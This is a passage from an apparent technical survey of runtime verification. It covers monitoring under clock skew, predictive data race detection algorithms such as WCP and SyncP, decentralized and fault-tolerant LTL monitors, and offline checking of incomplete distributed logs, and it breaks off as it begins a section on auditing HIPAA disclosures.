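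The solver considers all the unknown times together, so it can reach verdicts that adjusted limits miss. Suppose there are approvals at 5.7 and 10.1 and a deletion at 10.5, each approval lasts 5 seconds, and every recorded time can be off by 0.3 seconds. The first approval is recorded 4.8 seconds before the deletion and the second 0.4 seconds before it, so adjusted limits leave both approvals undecided. But the first approval happened at 5.4 or later, so it was still valid at 10.4, and the second happened by 10.4. If the deletion happened at or before 10.4, the first approval covered it, and if it happened after 10.4, the second did. The deletion therefore complied in every case, even though we cannot tell which approval covered it.

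Later work extended solver-based monitoring from LTL to more expressive languages. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) adds time limits and applies the method to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Earlier methods for monitoring these contracts assumed a global clock, but a contract can involve several blockchains, each with its own clock. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) adds specifications that compute output streams from input streams, for large industrial systems whose parts are far apart.

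A coin swap between two blockchains shows why the time limits matter. Alice locks a coin in a contract on one chain, and Bob locks one on the other. Alice claims Bob's coin by publishing a secret, which Bob then uses to claim hers. If Bob takes too long, the contract returns Alice's coin to her, so she ends up with both.

Suppose the protocol guarantees Bob at least 10 minutes between Alice's claim and the refund. If the recorded times are 11 minutes apart and the two chains' clocks can differ by 2 minutes, Bob had between 9 and 13 minutes, so the monitor cannot determine whether the swap met the guarantee. If the recorded times are 13 minutes apart, he had at least 11 minutes, so it met the guarantee. The protocol's designers can therefore make the guarantee checkable by setting the refund later by more than the largest possible clock difference.

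### The price of a loose bound

A looser bound on the skew produces more inconclusive verdicts and more work for the monitor. Suppose two machines each log ten events per second, with no messages between them. If the clocks can differ by half a second, any half-second holds about five events from each machine, which could have occurred in 252 orders. If the clocks can differ by a full second, there are ten events from each machine and 184,756 orders. Adding a third machine to the half-second case gives 756,756. A solver can avoid trying these orders one by one, but in difficult cases its running time can still grow very quickly. The 2017 paper on SMT solvers argues that any monitor has to choose among accuracy, concurrency and efficiency.

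A bound that is too tight is worse, because the true times may then violate the constraints. If the protocol fails and one clock is 3 seconds slow, a solver that assumes a skew of at most 0.2 seconds can return a wrong definite verdict. Messages sometimes make the false bound detectable. If a message's recorded arrival time is 3 seconds earlier than its recorded send time, no true times satisfy the constraints, which corresponds to the "out of model" verdict in Cimatti and colleagues' method. Without such a message, the output gives no sign of the error.

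*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) gives up some accuracy for speed. It reports that the number of possible event orders causes difficulty even when the monitor checks complete log files afterwards, if the files are large. Its requirements are written in signal temporal logic, so the monitor handles quantities that change over time. The method represents possible behaviour as sets of *value expressions*, which account for the regions where clock skew makes timing uncertain.

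Suppose a pump's pressure changes from 3 to 5 at a recorded time of 10.0 and clock skew can be up to 0.2 seconds. Between 9.8 and 10.2, the pressure may have stayed at 3, stayed at 5 or changed from one to the other. Summarizing these possibilities takes much less space than listing every possible time of the change, but it loses some of the connections between signals. A monitor that uses the summary can therefore return an inconclusive verdict where an exact method would decide. The approach can check requirements about the past and the future on complete logs, and requirements about the past during a run.

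### Using only the monitor's clock

The monitor can also ignore the machines' clocks and record when each message arrives. This removes the skew, but the recorded times then include the messages' transit delays. Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues study this problem in *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, for requirements expressed as timed automata with infinite runs. In a journal version, they attribute the delays to the circuitry between the system and the monitor, and note that these delays are often substantial and variable.

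A constant delay, or *latency*, cancels out when the monitor subtracts one arrival time from another. Only the variation in the delay, or *jitter*, remains. If the approval arrives at 10.0 seconds and the deletion at 15.4, the true time between them is 5.4 seconds plus or minus the jitter. If approvals expire after 5 seconds and the jitter is below 0.4 seconds, the approval had certainly expired before the deletion, whatever the latency.

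Time-stamping messages on arrival with a single clock works when all messages take the same route. If approvals and deletions come from different machines, their latencies can differ, which has the same effect as skew between two clocks. For example, if approvals take 0.5 seconds longer to arrive than deletions, an approval sent 0.3 seconds before a deletion arrives 0.2 seconds after it. To correct for this, engineers need to know the difference between the two latencies, just as they need a bound on the skew when they rely on the machines' own clocks.

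## Finding data races that the observed run did not show

Even when a monitor knows the exact order of events in a program with several threads, it may still need to find out whether another order was possible. A *thread* is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program and shares memory with them. The scheduler decides which thread runs next, so the threads can interleave differently in each run, and a record shows only one interleaving. A faulty program can pass its tests many times before the scheduler picks an order that breaks it.

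Threads coordinate through *locks*, which only one thread can hold at a time. The instructions a thread executes between acquiring and releasing a lock form a *critical section*. Two accesses to the same variable *conflict* if they come from different threads and at least one is a write. A *data race* is a pair of conflicting accesses that two threads can be ready to execute at the same moment.

*Predictive* race detection uses the record of one run to look for races in other runs of the same program. It determines which other runs are provably possible given the record. The record is complete, so there is no need to work out which traces could have produced it, as there was with defective records.

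### Happens-before

The standard test uses a relation that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. One event *happens before* another if the same thread executes it earlier, if it releases a lock that the other event later acquires, or if a chain of such steps connects them. The detector reports a race when happens-before does not order two conflicting accesses. Consider this run:

1. Thread 1 writes y.
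2. Thread 1 acquires the lock.
3. Thread 1 releases the lock.
4. Thread 2 acquires the lock.
5. Thread 2 releases the lock.
6. Thread 2 writes y.

The release at step 3 happens before the acquisition at step 4, so a chain connects the two writes and the detector reports nothing. But thread 2 could have gone first. After it runs steps 4 and 5, both threads are ready to write y, which is a race.

A detector can compute happens-before in a single pass with *vector clocks*. Each thread keeps a list of counters, one per thread, that records how much of each thread's execution happens before its own current point. When a thread releases a lock, it copies its list to the lock. When a thread acquires a lock, it raises each of its counters to at least the lock's value. In the example, thread 1 has the list (1, 0) when it writes y, and it copies that list to the lock on release. Thread 2 starts with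 (0, 1) and has (1, 1) after acquiring the lock. Its first counter now matches thread 1's counter at the write to y, so the two writes are ordered.

### Which other runs are possible

A *correct reordering* of a run meets four conditions:

- It contains only events from the original run.
- Each thread executes its events in the original order, from the beginning, but may stop early.
- Each read gets its value from the same write as before.
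- No two threads hold the same lock at once.

A deterministic thread executes the same instructions if its reads return the same values as in the original run. Any program that produced the original run can therefore also produce the reordering, so the detector does not need the program's code. A race is *predictable* if some correct reordering leads to a point where both accesses are next in their threads. In the example, the reordering consists of only steps 4 and 5.

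In this literature, a *sound* detector reports only real races, and a *complete* one reports every predictable race. A complete detector can still miss races that appear only when a read returns a different value and a thread takes another branch.

### Causally-precedes

*Sound Predictive Race Detection in Polynomial Time* (Smaragdakis et al., 2012) introduced the relation *causally-precedes* (CP), which orders fewer critical sections than happens-before. CP orders two critical sections on the same lock only if they contain conflicting accesses or events that CP already orders. CP steps can then form chains with happens-before steps. Both critical sections in the example are empty, so CP does not order the two writes, and a detector based on CP reports the race.

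On real programs, one run with CP found several races that ten rounds of happens-before detection had missed. Kini, Mathur and Viswanathan (2017), in *Dynamic Race Prediction in Linear Time*, point out that the happens-before detector in this comparison examined the record in short pieces, or *windows*, and so missed races between distant events. CP also needs windows on long records, because nobody knows a linear-time algorithm for it.

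CP is only *weakly* sound. Its first report guarantees a race or a deadlock (threads waiting forever for each other's locks), but later reports have no guarantee. Kini and colleagues also found that the original soundness proof was wrong, and they took several years to find a correct one, which also covers their own relation.

### Searching with a solver

Huang, Meredith and Rosu (2014), in *Maximal Sound Predictive Race Detection with Control Flow Abstraction*, aim to find every race that the record can prove. Detectors of this kind give each event an unknown position and pass the conditions for a valid run to a constraint solver. If Oᵢ is the position of step i, the constraints for the example are:

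O₁ < O₂ < O₃ and O₄ < O₅ < O₆

O₃ < O₄ or O₅ < O₂

O₁ = O₆

The first line keeps each thread in order, the second prevents the critical sections from overlapping, and the third requires the two writes to race. One solution puts step 4 at position 1, step 5 at 2, both writes at 3, and steps 2 and 3 at 4 and 5. Under further constraints, each read must come after the write it read from in the observed run, and every other write to that variable must come before that write or after the read.

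Huang and his co-authors also use information about where threads branch, which lets them consider more possible runs. A read normally has to return the value it returned in the observed run, because a different value could change which instructions follow, but this restriction is unnecessary if no later branch depends on the read. Runtime Verification, the company that develops a tool based on this work, says on its *RV-Predict/C* page that the tool finds every race that any other sound detector could find in the same record.

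That guarantee no longer holds when the trace is split into windows. Solvers need these windows because their running time can grow exponentially. Small windows often separate the two accesses in a race, and with large ones the solver runs out of time.

### Weak-causally-precedes

Kini and colleagues weaken CP further and obtain a linear-time algorithm. Suppose thread 1 writes y and then writes x inside a critical section. Thread 2 then reads y and x, in that order, inside a critical section on the same lock. Both sections access x, so CP orders the whole first section before the whole second one, and therefore thread 1's write to y before thread 2's read of y.

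The *weak-causally-precedes* (WCP) relation orders thread 1's release of the lock before thread 2's read of x, but not before its earlier read of y. That leaves the read of y unordered with thread 1's write to y, so WCP reports a race. The race is real, because thread 2 can acquire the lock first and be about to read y when thread 1 is about to write it. If thread 2 read x before y, WCP would correctly order the accesses to y, because the read of x needs thread 1's write to x, which comes after thread 1's write to y.

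WCP has the same weak soundness as CP. Its algorithm analyzes the whole record using vector clocks and queues of past critical sections. The queues can grow in proportion to the length of the record, but in tests the number of entries was usually less than 3 percent of the number of events.

### Keeping the locks in order

Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan (2020), in *Optimal Prediction of Synchronization-Preserving Races*, instead allow any correct reordering in which the remaining critical sections on each lock keep their original order. Reads and writes may change places, and whole critical sections may drop out, as thread 1's does in the first example.

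Their algorithm, SyncP, builds the set of events that must occur before both threads are ready for the two accesses:

1. Start with the event just before each access in its own thread.
2. For every event in the set, add all earlier events of its thread.
3. For every read in the set, add the write that supplied its value.
4. If the set contains two acquisitions of the same lock, add the release that belongs to the earlier one.
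5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing new appears.

The two accesses form a synchronization-preserving race exactly when neither is in the final set. The algorithm does not need to search for an order, because Mathur and colleagues prove that the events in the set can keep their original order. The set only grows as the algorithm moves to later accesses in the same threads, so the algorithm extends the previous set instead of starting again. For a fixed number of threads and variables, the total time is close to linear in the length of the record.

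The next table lists the verdicts for four runs, derived from the definitions. Angle brackets mark critical sections on one lock, and thread 1 runs first.

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Happens-before | CP | WCP | SyncP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| write y, ⟨ ⟩ | ⟨ ⟩, write y | missed | found | found | found |
| write y, ⟨write x⟩ | ⟨read y, read x⟩ | missed | missed | found | found |
| write y, ⟨write y⟩ | ⟨write y⟩ | missed | missed | missed | found |
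| ⟨write y⟩ | ⟨ ⟩, write y | missed | found | found | missed |

In the third run, a programmer has protected one of thread 1's writes but forgotten to protect the other. The unprotected write comes before thread 1's critical section, which CP and WCP order before thread 2's write because the section also writes y. They therefore order the unprotected write before thread 2's write and miss the race. SyncP needs only thread 2's acquisition in its set, so it reports the race.

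In the fourth run, the race requires thread 2 to finish its critical section before thread 1 enters its own. SyncP starts with thread 1's acquisition and thread 2's release. Step 2 adds thread 2's acquisition, step 4 adds thread 1's release, and step 2 then adds thread 1's write. Because that write is one of the two accesses in the race, SyncP reports nothing. *Optimistic Prediction of Synchronization-Reversal Data Races* (2024) addresses races of this kind.

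Every race that SyncP reports is real, and none can turn out to be only a deadlock. However, its memory use can grow almost in proportion to the record. Mathur and colleagues prove that any single-pass algorithm for these races has the same problem. They also give a counterexample to the soundness theorem of another published relation, strong-dependently-precedes, and its authors confirmed the error. This error and the faulty CP proof are reasons to check a predicted race by constructing the run that exposes it.

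### Why exact prediction is hard

To find every predictable race, a detector has to choose which events to include in the reordering and then order them. Locks complicate the choice of events. If a thread stops while holding a lock, no other thread can acquire it afterwards. Letting the thread finish its critical section releases the lock but adds events, which may require further events or include one of the two racing accesses.

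Reads make the second choice difficult. If a read gets its value from a write w and another thread also writes the variable, that other write has to come before w or after the read. Every such write has the same two options, and choosing one can rule out options elsewhere. Twenty independent choices of this kind give about a million combinations.

In *The Complexity of Dynamic Data Race Prediction*, Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan (2020) analyse how hard it is to predict data races from a trace of n events and k threads. Their general algorithm takes time at most proportional to k · n²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, or about nᵏ when critical sections are not deeply nested and little data flows between them. Both bounds are polynomial in n for a fixed number of threads, but with ten threads and a million events, nᵏ is 10⁶⁰.

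They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, and *W[1]-hard* in the number of threads. The second result means that the exponent of n in any algorithm's running time probably has to grow as threads are added. Even for two threads, no algorithm can do substantially better than n² unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. For a record of 100 million events, n² is 10¹⁶.

The problem is easier when the communication between threads forms a tree, as when several clients exchange data only with one server. It can then be solved in close to n² time for any moderate number of threads. The problem can be solved in linear time if the reordering may reverse only a fixed number of pairs of conflicting writes or lock acquisitions, and the number of threads and similar quantities are constant.

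The paper on SyncP shows that prediction is already W[1]-hard for traces with a single lock and two critical sections, where a reordering can reverse at most one pair. If reorderings must keep critical sections in their original order, SyncP solves the problem in nearly linear time, regardless of how many writes change order.

### Races found and time taken

Kini and colleagues ran three detectors on the same records from 18 Java programs. Across all the programs, WCP found 405 distinct pairs of program locations in a race, happens-before found 397, and the solver-based tool RVPredict found 89. RVPredict's total takes its best result for each program from several settings, with windows of 1,000 to 10,000 events. On the search program lusearch, WCP and happens-before each found 160 races and RVPredict found none. In more than 25 of the races in the development environment Eclipse, the two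 accesses were at least 4.8 million events apart, too far for any practical window to contain both. In each of two programs, RVPredict found one race that the other detectors missed.

The test gives much stronger evidence for processing the whole record than for using WCP. Happens-before without windows found all but eight of the races that WCP found, and it took less time. On Eclipse's 87 million events, for example, it took 4 minutes 18 seconds, while WCP took 6 minutes 51 seconds.

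SyncP was tested on one trace from each of 30 programs, two billion events in total, with a limit of one hour per program. SHB extends happens-before so that its reports remain sound after the first race. M2, from *Fast, Sound and Effectively Complete Dynamic Race Prediction* (2019), is sound and can find more races, but its running time can grow with the fourth power of the trace's length.

| Method | Events in a race with an earlier one | Source-code lines involved | Total time |
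| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHB | 29,520 | 157 | 1 h 51 min |
| WCP | 29,133 | 134 | at least 3 h 15 min |
| M2 | 1,846 | 131 | at least 8 h 30 min |
| SyncP | 30,862 | 178 | 2 h 40 min |

M2 ran out of time on eight programs, which accounts for its low counts. On the others, it found almost the same races as SyncP. WCP found fewer races than SHB even though its relation orders fewer events. This is probably because the testers kept WCP sound after the first report by ordering each racing pair before continuing, which can hide later races.

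Mathur and colleagues conclude that SyncP captures many races that other methods miss. In 11 of the 30 programs, it found races that happens-before missed. It found races at 21 more source-code lines than SHB, but 14 of those lines came from a single program, luindex. In the program tsp, the two accesses in SyncP's most distant race were 224 million events apart, compared with 11,000 for SHB and WCP.

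### From races to patterns of events

A program can be free of data races and still fail because of how its threads interleave. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (Ang and Mathur, 2023) gives the example of a Java class with a list and a counter. The method *play* adds an entry to the list and then sets the counter, and *reset* clears the list and then sets the counter to zero. Each step is safe on its own, so there is no data race. But if *reset* runs between the two steps of *play*, the list is empty and the counter is not zero.

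One approach is to check whether the recorded run can be reordered into one that matches a description of forbidden behaviour. To limit the search, it allows only reorderings under *trace equivalence*, in which neighbouring events may swap places if they are independent. Events of the same thread are never independent, and neither are conflicting accesses or operations on the same lock. Every event stays in the run, and critical sections on the same lock keep their order, so this approach can find about as much as happens-before analysis.

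Even this problem takes a long time to solve for an arbitrary finite-state description. An algorithm from 1989 takes time proportional to nᵅ, where α is typically the number of threads. Ang and Mathur prove that, under a standard complexity assumption, no algorithm is substantially faster. An ordinary monitor, which checks only the observed order, needs linear time and constant memory.

Ang and Mathur therefore restrict the descriptions to *patterns*. A pattern a₁, …, a_d matches any run that contains these events in this order, with anything in between. This restriction fits the hypothesis that many concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few events. They prove that one pass in linear time with constant memory is enough for patterns and finite unions of them.

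The reason a fast search is possible is that the monitor does not have to try every combination of events. Each label names a thread as well as an action, so all events with the same label have a fixed order. A chosen set of events can appear in the pattern's order exactly when none of them has to happen before one that the pattern puts ahead of it. The search can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the first event labelled a₁.
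2. Choose the first event labelled a₂ that does not have to come before the chosen a₁.
3. Continue in the same way, comparing each candidate with all the events chosen so far.

Choosing the earliest suitable event is always safe, because any event that must come before it must also come before later events with the same label. A later choice would only rule out more candidates. This version needs several passes, while Ang and Mathur's algorithm needs one. They also built PatternTrack, a version that uses vector clocks. They compared it with the 1989 algorithm on Java programs and report that it is effective on large applications.

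For the approval policy, the pattern "delete, then approve" describes a violation if the run has only one approval. With two approvals, it also matches the compliant run "approve, delete, approve", because a pattern can specify which events must occur but not which must be absent. A simpler method is to use vector clocks to check, at each deletion, whether any approval happens before it. An equivalent run with a deletion before every approval exists exactly when some deletion has no approval that happens before it.

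Suppose thread 1 records the approval and then acquires and releases a lock, and thread 2 acquires and releases the same lock and then deletes a file. Every equivalent run complies because the approval happens before the deletion, but thread 2 could have run first and deleted the file without an approval. SyncP shows this because its set of necessary events for the deletion contains thread 2's critical section but not the approval. If thread 2 had read a flag in its critical section that thread 1 set after the approval, the set would include the approval, and the record would not prove that a violation is possible.

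### Wider reorderings and missing events

Later work tries to prove more runs possible from the same record. *Tolerate Control Flow Changes for Sound Data Race Prediction* infers races in runs where a thread may take a different branch. Correct reorderings exclude such runs. Its tool, ToccRace, processed 3.4 terabytes of records from the MySQL database. *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring* (2026) studies a wider equivalence for temporal requirements, under which two runs match if each thread performs the same operations and each read gets its value from the same write. Conflicting writes can then change places, which brings back the ordering problem that makes exact race prediction hard. *Enhanced Data Race Prediction Through Modular Reasoning* (2025) and *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (2026) also address race prediction.

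All of these methods need a record of the events that fix the order between threads. Suppose in the first example thread 1 sets a flag inside its critical section, and thread 2 reads the flag inside its own and writes y only if the flag is set. The two writes to y then cannot race. If the read is missing from the record, CP, WCP and SyncP all report a race that cannot occur. Happens-before reports no race, because it keeps the critical sections in order whatever they contain. A missing lock operation can make happens-before give wrong results as well.

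*Precise and Maximal Race Detection from Incomplete Traces* (2016) presents RDIT, a tool that detects data races when events are missing from a trace. If the events inside a method are missing, RDIT relies on the recorded information about the call to that method. It assumes that the missing events may have synchronized threads only if the method had access to memory that was also in use elsewhere. Under this model, RDIT raises no false alarms and considers as many runs as the incomplete trace can justify.

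## Several monitors that each see part of the system

In a system spread over several machines, often no single place receives all the events. Suppose machine A grants approvals, machine B deletes files, and each has its own monitor. Neither monitor can check the approval policy alone, because A's monitor receives no deletions and B's monitor cannot distinguish approved deletions from unapproved ones.

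Sending every event to a central monitor takes many messages. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives the example of a car's seat-belt warning, which depends on the speed, the seat sensors and the belts. These components share a communication bus with functions that need fast responses, so constant sensor reports could slow those functions down. In the paper's method, the monitors send each other partly evaluated formulas instead.

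### Rewriting the requirement after each event

The method builds on formula progression, the event-by-event rewriting from the first section. If P(φ) is the result of rewriting φ, the rules are:

- A basic statement becomes true if it holds in the current step and false otherwise.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes P(φ) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes P(φ) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes P(ψ) ∨ (P(φ) ∧ φ U ψ).
- For "and", "or" and "not", the monitor rewrites the parts and combines the results.

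If φ is the approval policy, these rules simplify to:

P(φ) = approve ∨ (¬delete ∧ φ)

Here *approve* and *delete* are true or false depending on what happens in the current step. Two machines can act in the same step, and the formula allows an approval and a deletion in the same step.

The monitor returns a verdict when the formula becomes true or false. Bauer and Falcone state that the verdict is otherwise inconclusive. However, the rules, like Basin and colleagues' algorithm, do not detect every formula that no run can satisfy.

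### Passing on what a monitor cannot check

With several monitors, a basic statement may concern another machine. The monitor then replaces it with "this held one step ago". If the next monitor cannot check it either, it becomes "two steps ago", and so on. Each monitor stores its own recent events, so it can look up the answer when a formula about them arrives. At every step, each monitor does the following:

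1. It reads its own events and joins its current formula to any formulas it has received, using "and".
2. It rewrites the result.
3. If the formula is now true or false, it returns that verdict.
4. Otherwise, if the formula contains statements about the past that it cannot check, it sends the whole formula to a monitor that can check the oldest of them. A fixed order breaks ties. It then keeps only a placeholder until another formula arrives.

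The next table follows the approval policy through a run with a deletion at step 1 and an approval at step 2.

| Step | Event | A's formula after rewriting | B's formula after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | no deletion at step 0, and the policy holds from step 1 | an approval at step 0, or the policy holds from step 1 |
| 1 | deletion | no deletion at step 1, and the policy holds from step 2 | an approval at step 1 |
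| 2 | approval | false | false |

The monitors swap formulas after steps 0 and 1. At step 2, one step after the violation, A's monitor returns false even though it observes an approval, because the formula from B refers to step 1.

Delays can be longer with more monitors. In Bauer and Falcone's example, a, b and c must eventually hold in the same step, and a separate monitor observes each. All three hold at step 1, and the monitor for c sends on the formula "a and b held one step ago" to be checked. The monitor for a confirms its part at step 2, and the monitor for b confirms the rest at step 3. With n monitors, a formula can wait on at most n − 1 others and reaches one of them per step. A verdict therefore comes at most n steps later than with full observation, and each monitor needs to store only its last n events.

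### Counting the messages

Bauer and Falcone compared their method with a central monitor that receives one message per step from each of three components. They tested 1,000 random formulas of each size, then 1,000 formulas for each of several common requirement patterns.

| Formulas | Messages, as a share of the central monitor's | Increase in steps before a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, sizes 1 to 6 | 24 to 28% | 5 to 19% |
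| Precedence patterns | 8% | 0.3% |
| Response patterns | 19% | 0.04% |

The approval policy is a precedence requirement, but decentralized monitoring does not reduce the number of messages in the two-machine example. Each monitor sends a message at every step until the verdict, which makes as many in total as in Bauer and Falcone's central arrangement. A central monitor on machine A would need only half as many.

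A single message is enough. The method assumes that every message arrives exactly one step after it was sent, so the absence of a message is also informative. B's monitor could send a message only at its first deletion, and A's monitor could take silence to mean that nobody has deleted anything. *Efficient LTL Decentralized Monitoring Framework Using Formula Simplification Table* (2018) uses a related idea. It precomputes rewriting results to find the smallest set of values that the monitors have to send. In *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018), the monitors communicate in a fixed rotation, ordered for example by how many of the formula's statements each can check.

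Counting messages also favours methods that send fewer but larger ones. A message to the central monitor contains one step's observations, while Bauer and Falcone's monitors send whole formulas. Bauer and Falcone did not compare the sizes of these messages.

### Central, travelling and divided monitors

El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018) also measure size in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications: Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation*. They replace the formula with an *execution history encoding*, a table with one entry for each combination of step and state of an ordinary monitor. Each entry is a condition on the observations that is true exactly when the monitor is in that state at that step. For the approval policy, the entry for "violated" at step 1 is "no approval at step 1, and a deletion at step 1".

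Each monitor fills in what it has observed. If there is a deletion and no approval at step 1, A's entry becomes "a deletion at step 1" and B's becomes "no approval at step 1". When A's monitor receives B's table, it joins the two entries with "or" and fills in its own observations again, which makes the entry true. Joining them with "or" is safe because both entries have the same truth value in the actual run. Two monitors with the same information reach the same state even if messages arrive late, twice or out of order.

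Once a state is certain, the monitor deletes all earlier entries. Until then, the table grows with the square of the number of steps it covers, and simplifying the conditions can take exponential time.

El-Hokayem and Falcone used this encoding to compare three arrangements:

- In *orchestration*, every component sends its observations to one central monitor.
- In *migration*, the table travels from one component to the next, much as formulas do in Bauer and Falcone's method.
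- In *choreography*, each component monitors a part of the formula and sends only its verdicts on that part to the monitor that needs them. The monitors form a tree, and the one at the root gives the overall verdict.

| Arrangement | Messages per step | Size of each message | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration | one from each other component | one component's observations | constant |
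| Migration | at most one per travelling table | grows with the square of the number of components | grows with the number of components |
| Choreography | grows with the number of links in the tree | constant | can be as long as the run |

Choreography has the worst delay because a part of a formula can be harder to monitor than the whole. El-Hokayem and Falcone give the example "a occurs infinitely often, and a does not occur infinitely often". The whole formula is false from the start, but neither half ever gets a definite verdict.

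In simulations with random formulas and six components, migration sent about one message every two steps, and choreography sent almost six per step. But on one type of random trace, migration sent the most data, averaging 133 units per step, compared with 96 for orchestration and 52 for choreography. On another type, migration sent less than orchestration. Average delays on the first type were 0.7 steps for orchestration, 1.8 for migration and 2.6 for choreography. Orchestration needed no simplification because all the observations for a step arrive together, but it puts all the work on one machine, and only choreography spread the work.

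They also used 100 traces from Chiron, a user-interface system that they divided into four components. Chiron's dispatcher must not notify anyone of an event before receiving it, a requirement with the same form as the approval policy. Choreography had a shorter delay than migration on this requirement. On two others, choreography's average delay was 134 and 117 steps, in traces of 279 events. Its busiest monitor simplified about 2,800 and 3,400 conditions in a single step, compared with 12 and 17 for a version of migration that visits the components in rotation.

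El-Hokayem and Falcone blame the rule that divided the formulas, which assigned each part to the component it mentions most often. An engineer can avoid this problem by dividing the requirement by hand. *Bringing Runtime Verification Home* (2018) describes smart-home monitors that work much like choreography, with each monitor sending its verdict for a given time to the monitors that depend on it.

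### Monitors that crash

All these methods assume that messages always arrive and that the machines count the same steps. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) lets processes change state independently but keeps a common clock. *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, does without the common clock and lets monitors crash.

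In one model, the monitors communicate through shared memory. For each state of the system, a monitor samples what it can observe, reads and writes the memory a fixed number of times, and returns a verdict. It cannot wait for another monitor, because it cannot tell a slow monitor from a crashed one. A fast monitor may therefore have only its own sample when it returns its verdict. By a classic result in distributed computing, such monitors cannot always agree on what the state is, so they sometimes return different verdicts on the same state.

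Someone then has to interpret the monitors' verdicts together. As a minimal condition for this, Bonakdarpour and colleagues require that the monitors never return the same set of verdicts on a correct run and an incorrect one. Whether a run counts as correct depends only on the samples of the monitors that ran, since they cannot detect an event that only a crashed monitor could have observed.

The verdicts true and false are not always enough to meet this condition. In an example from Bonakdarpour and colleagues, monitors need three verdicts even for a system with one possible request and one possible acknowledgement, which is correct if both or neither have occurred.

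The same happens with a simplified approval policy that allows a deletion only if there is also an approval. Suppose monitor A observes approvals, B observes deletions and C observes views, and they run one after another, starting with C. Let a, b and c be their verdicts.

| Monitors that ran | Their samples together | Compliant | Set of verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | view | yes | {c} |
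| C, then B | view, deletion | no | {c, b} |
| C, then B, then A | view, deletion, approval | yes | {c, b, a} |

C's monitor finishes before the others start, so its verdict is c in every row. For the same reason, B's verdict is b in the last two rows. If b were the same as c, the first two rows would have the same set of verdicts, although one run complies and the other does not. So b and c must differ. If a were the same as either of them, the last two rows would have the same set. The monitors therefore need three different verdicts.

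A new verdict is needed each time a further sample reverses the answer. A requirement's *alternation number*, k, is the largest number of such reversals. According to *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025), k + 1 verdicts are always enough in a restricted setting. In the example, k is 2. For the rule that no deletion ever occurs, k is 1, because a deletion makes the run incorrect and no later sample can change that. Two verdicts are therefore enough for this rule, and a single "false" means a violation.

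In a more general setting, and with a broader definition of k, 2k + 4 verdicts are enough. Bonakdarpour and colleagues describe a matching family of logics, whose truth values are true, false, and k + 1 grades each of "presumably true" and "presumably false". With two kinds of request, a monitor that has received only the first request returns "presumably false" at the lower grade, and the acknowledgement of that request changes the verdict to "presumably true" at the same grade. The second request then changes it to "presumably false" at the higher grade, and its acknowledgement to "presumably true" at that grade. The grade shows how much evidence supports each verdict, but Bonakdarpour and colleagues leave open what a collection of such verdicts formally means.

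Their model also assumes that the system stays in each state until every monitor has finished. The 2025 paper credits Rodríguez and Castañeda with the first monitors that need no such pause. These monitors check *linearizability*, the requirement that every operation on a shared object appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. In exchange, Rodríguez weakens the completeness requirement for the monitors.

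### Local logs that are missing or stop early

When the check can wait until after the run, engineers can collect each component's log and compare the logs with a model of the system. In *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2022) call such a collection of local logs a *multi-trace*. Their models are *interactions*, which resemble sequence diagrams and specify the messages that components exchange and the order in which each component sends and receives them. The method needs no clocks, and it works even if some logs are missing and the others stop at different times.

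For the approval policy, the model could be that A sends B an approval notice, and B receives it and then sends any number of delete commands. The logs pass if adding events to the end of each one could produce a complete run of the model. The algorithm searches for such a run with these rules:

1. If the next entry in some log is an event that the model allows next, remove the entry and advance the model.
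2. If a component has no entries left, delete that component from the model.
3. If no entries remain in any log, return "pass".
4. If no rule applies, go back and try another choice. If every choice fails, return "fail".

Suppose A's log is missing and B's log is "receive notice, delete". The model does not allow the receipt yet, because A has to send the notice first. Since A has no entries, the algorithm removes A from the model. The model then allows the receipt and the deletion, so the logs pass.

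If B's log contains only "delete", the logs fail whether or not A's log is available, because the model requires B to receive a notice first. This verdict relies on B's log being complete from its beginning. If the logging software discards old entries to save space, the receipt may have been among them, and the method would then raise a false alarm.

Mahe and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "pass" exactly when the logs can be extended to a run of the model. "Fail" therefore corresponds to the verdict false over all possible traces, but "pass" covers both true and inconclusive. A set of empty logs always passes. If the machines exchange no messages, the logs "approve" and "delete" also pass, because they don't show which came first. Timestamps could sometimes show the order if the clocks differ by at most a known amount, but the algorithm does not use them.

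The search can take a long time because the problem is NP-hard. In Mahe and colleagues' main example, a subscriber registers with a message broker, which then forwards a publisher's messages. A message may have been published before or after the registration, and the algorithm may have to try both orders. Mahe and colleagues tested their tool, HIBOU, on four models from the literature, including a protocol for buying books and one for sending data over an unreliable channel. They generated logs from each model, cut them short at random, and altered some by swapping events, exchanging whole logs or inserting extra events. The tool accepted the shortened logs and detected the altered ones that no longer fitted the model.

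## Auditing medical disclosures against an incomplete log

Most of the requirements so far concern a few kinds of event, such as approvals and deletions, but privacy law has to cover every patient, recipient and message. In the United States, the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) determines when a hospital may disclose a patient's health information. To show that it complied, a hospital has to check its disclosures against the rule, but its logs often lack facts that the rule depends on. Stanford University's *HIPAA Security* policy requires its hospital's logs to record at least the type, result, time, user and program of each event. It doesn't list the event's purpose, which many HIPAA clauses depend on.

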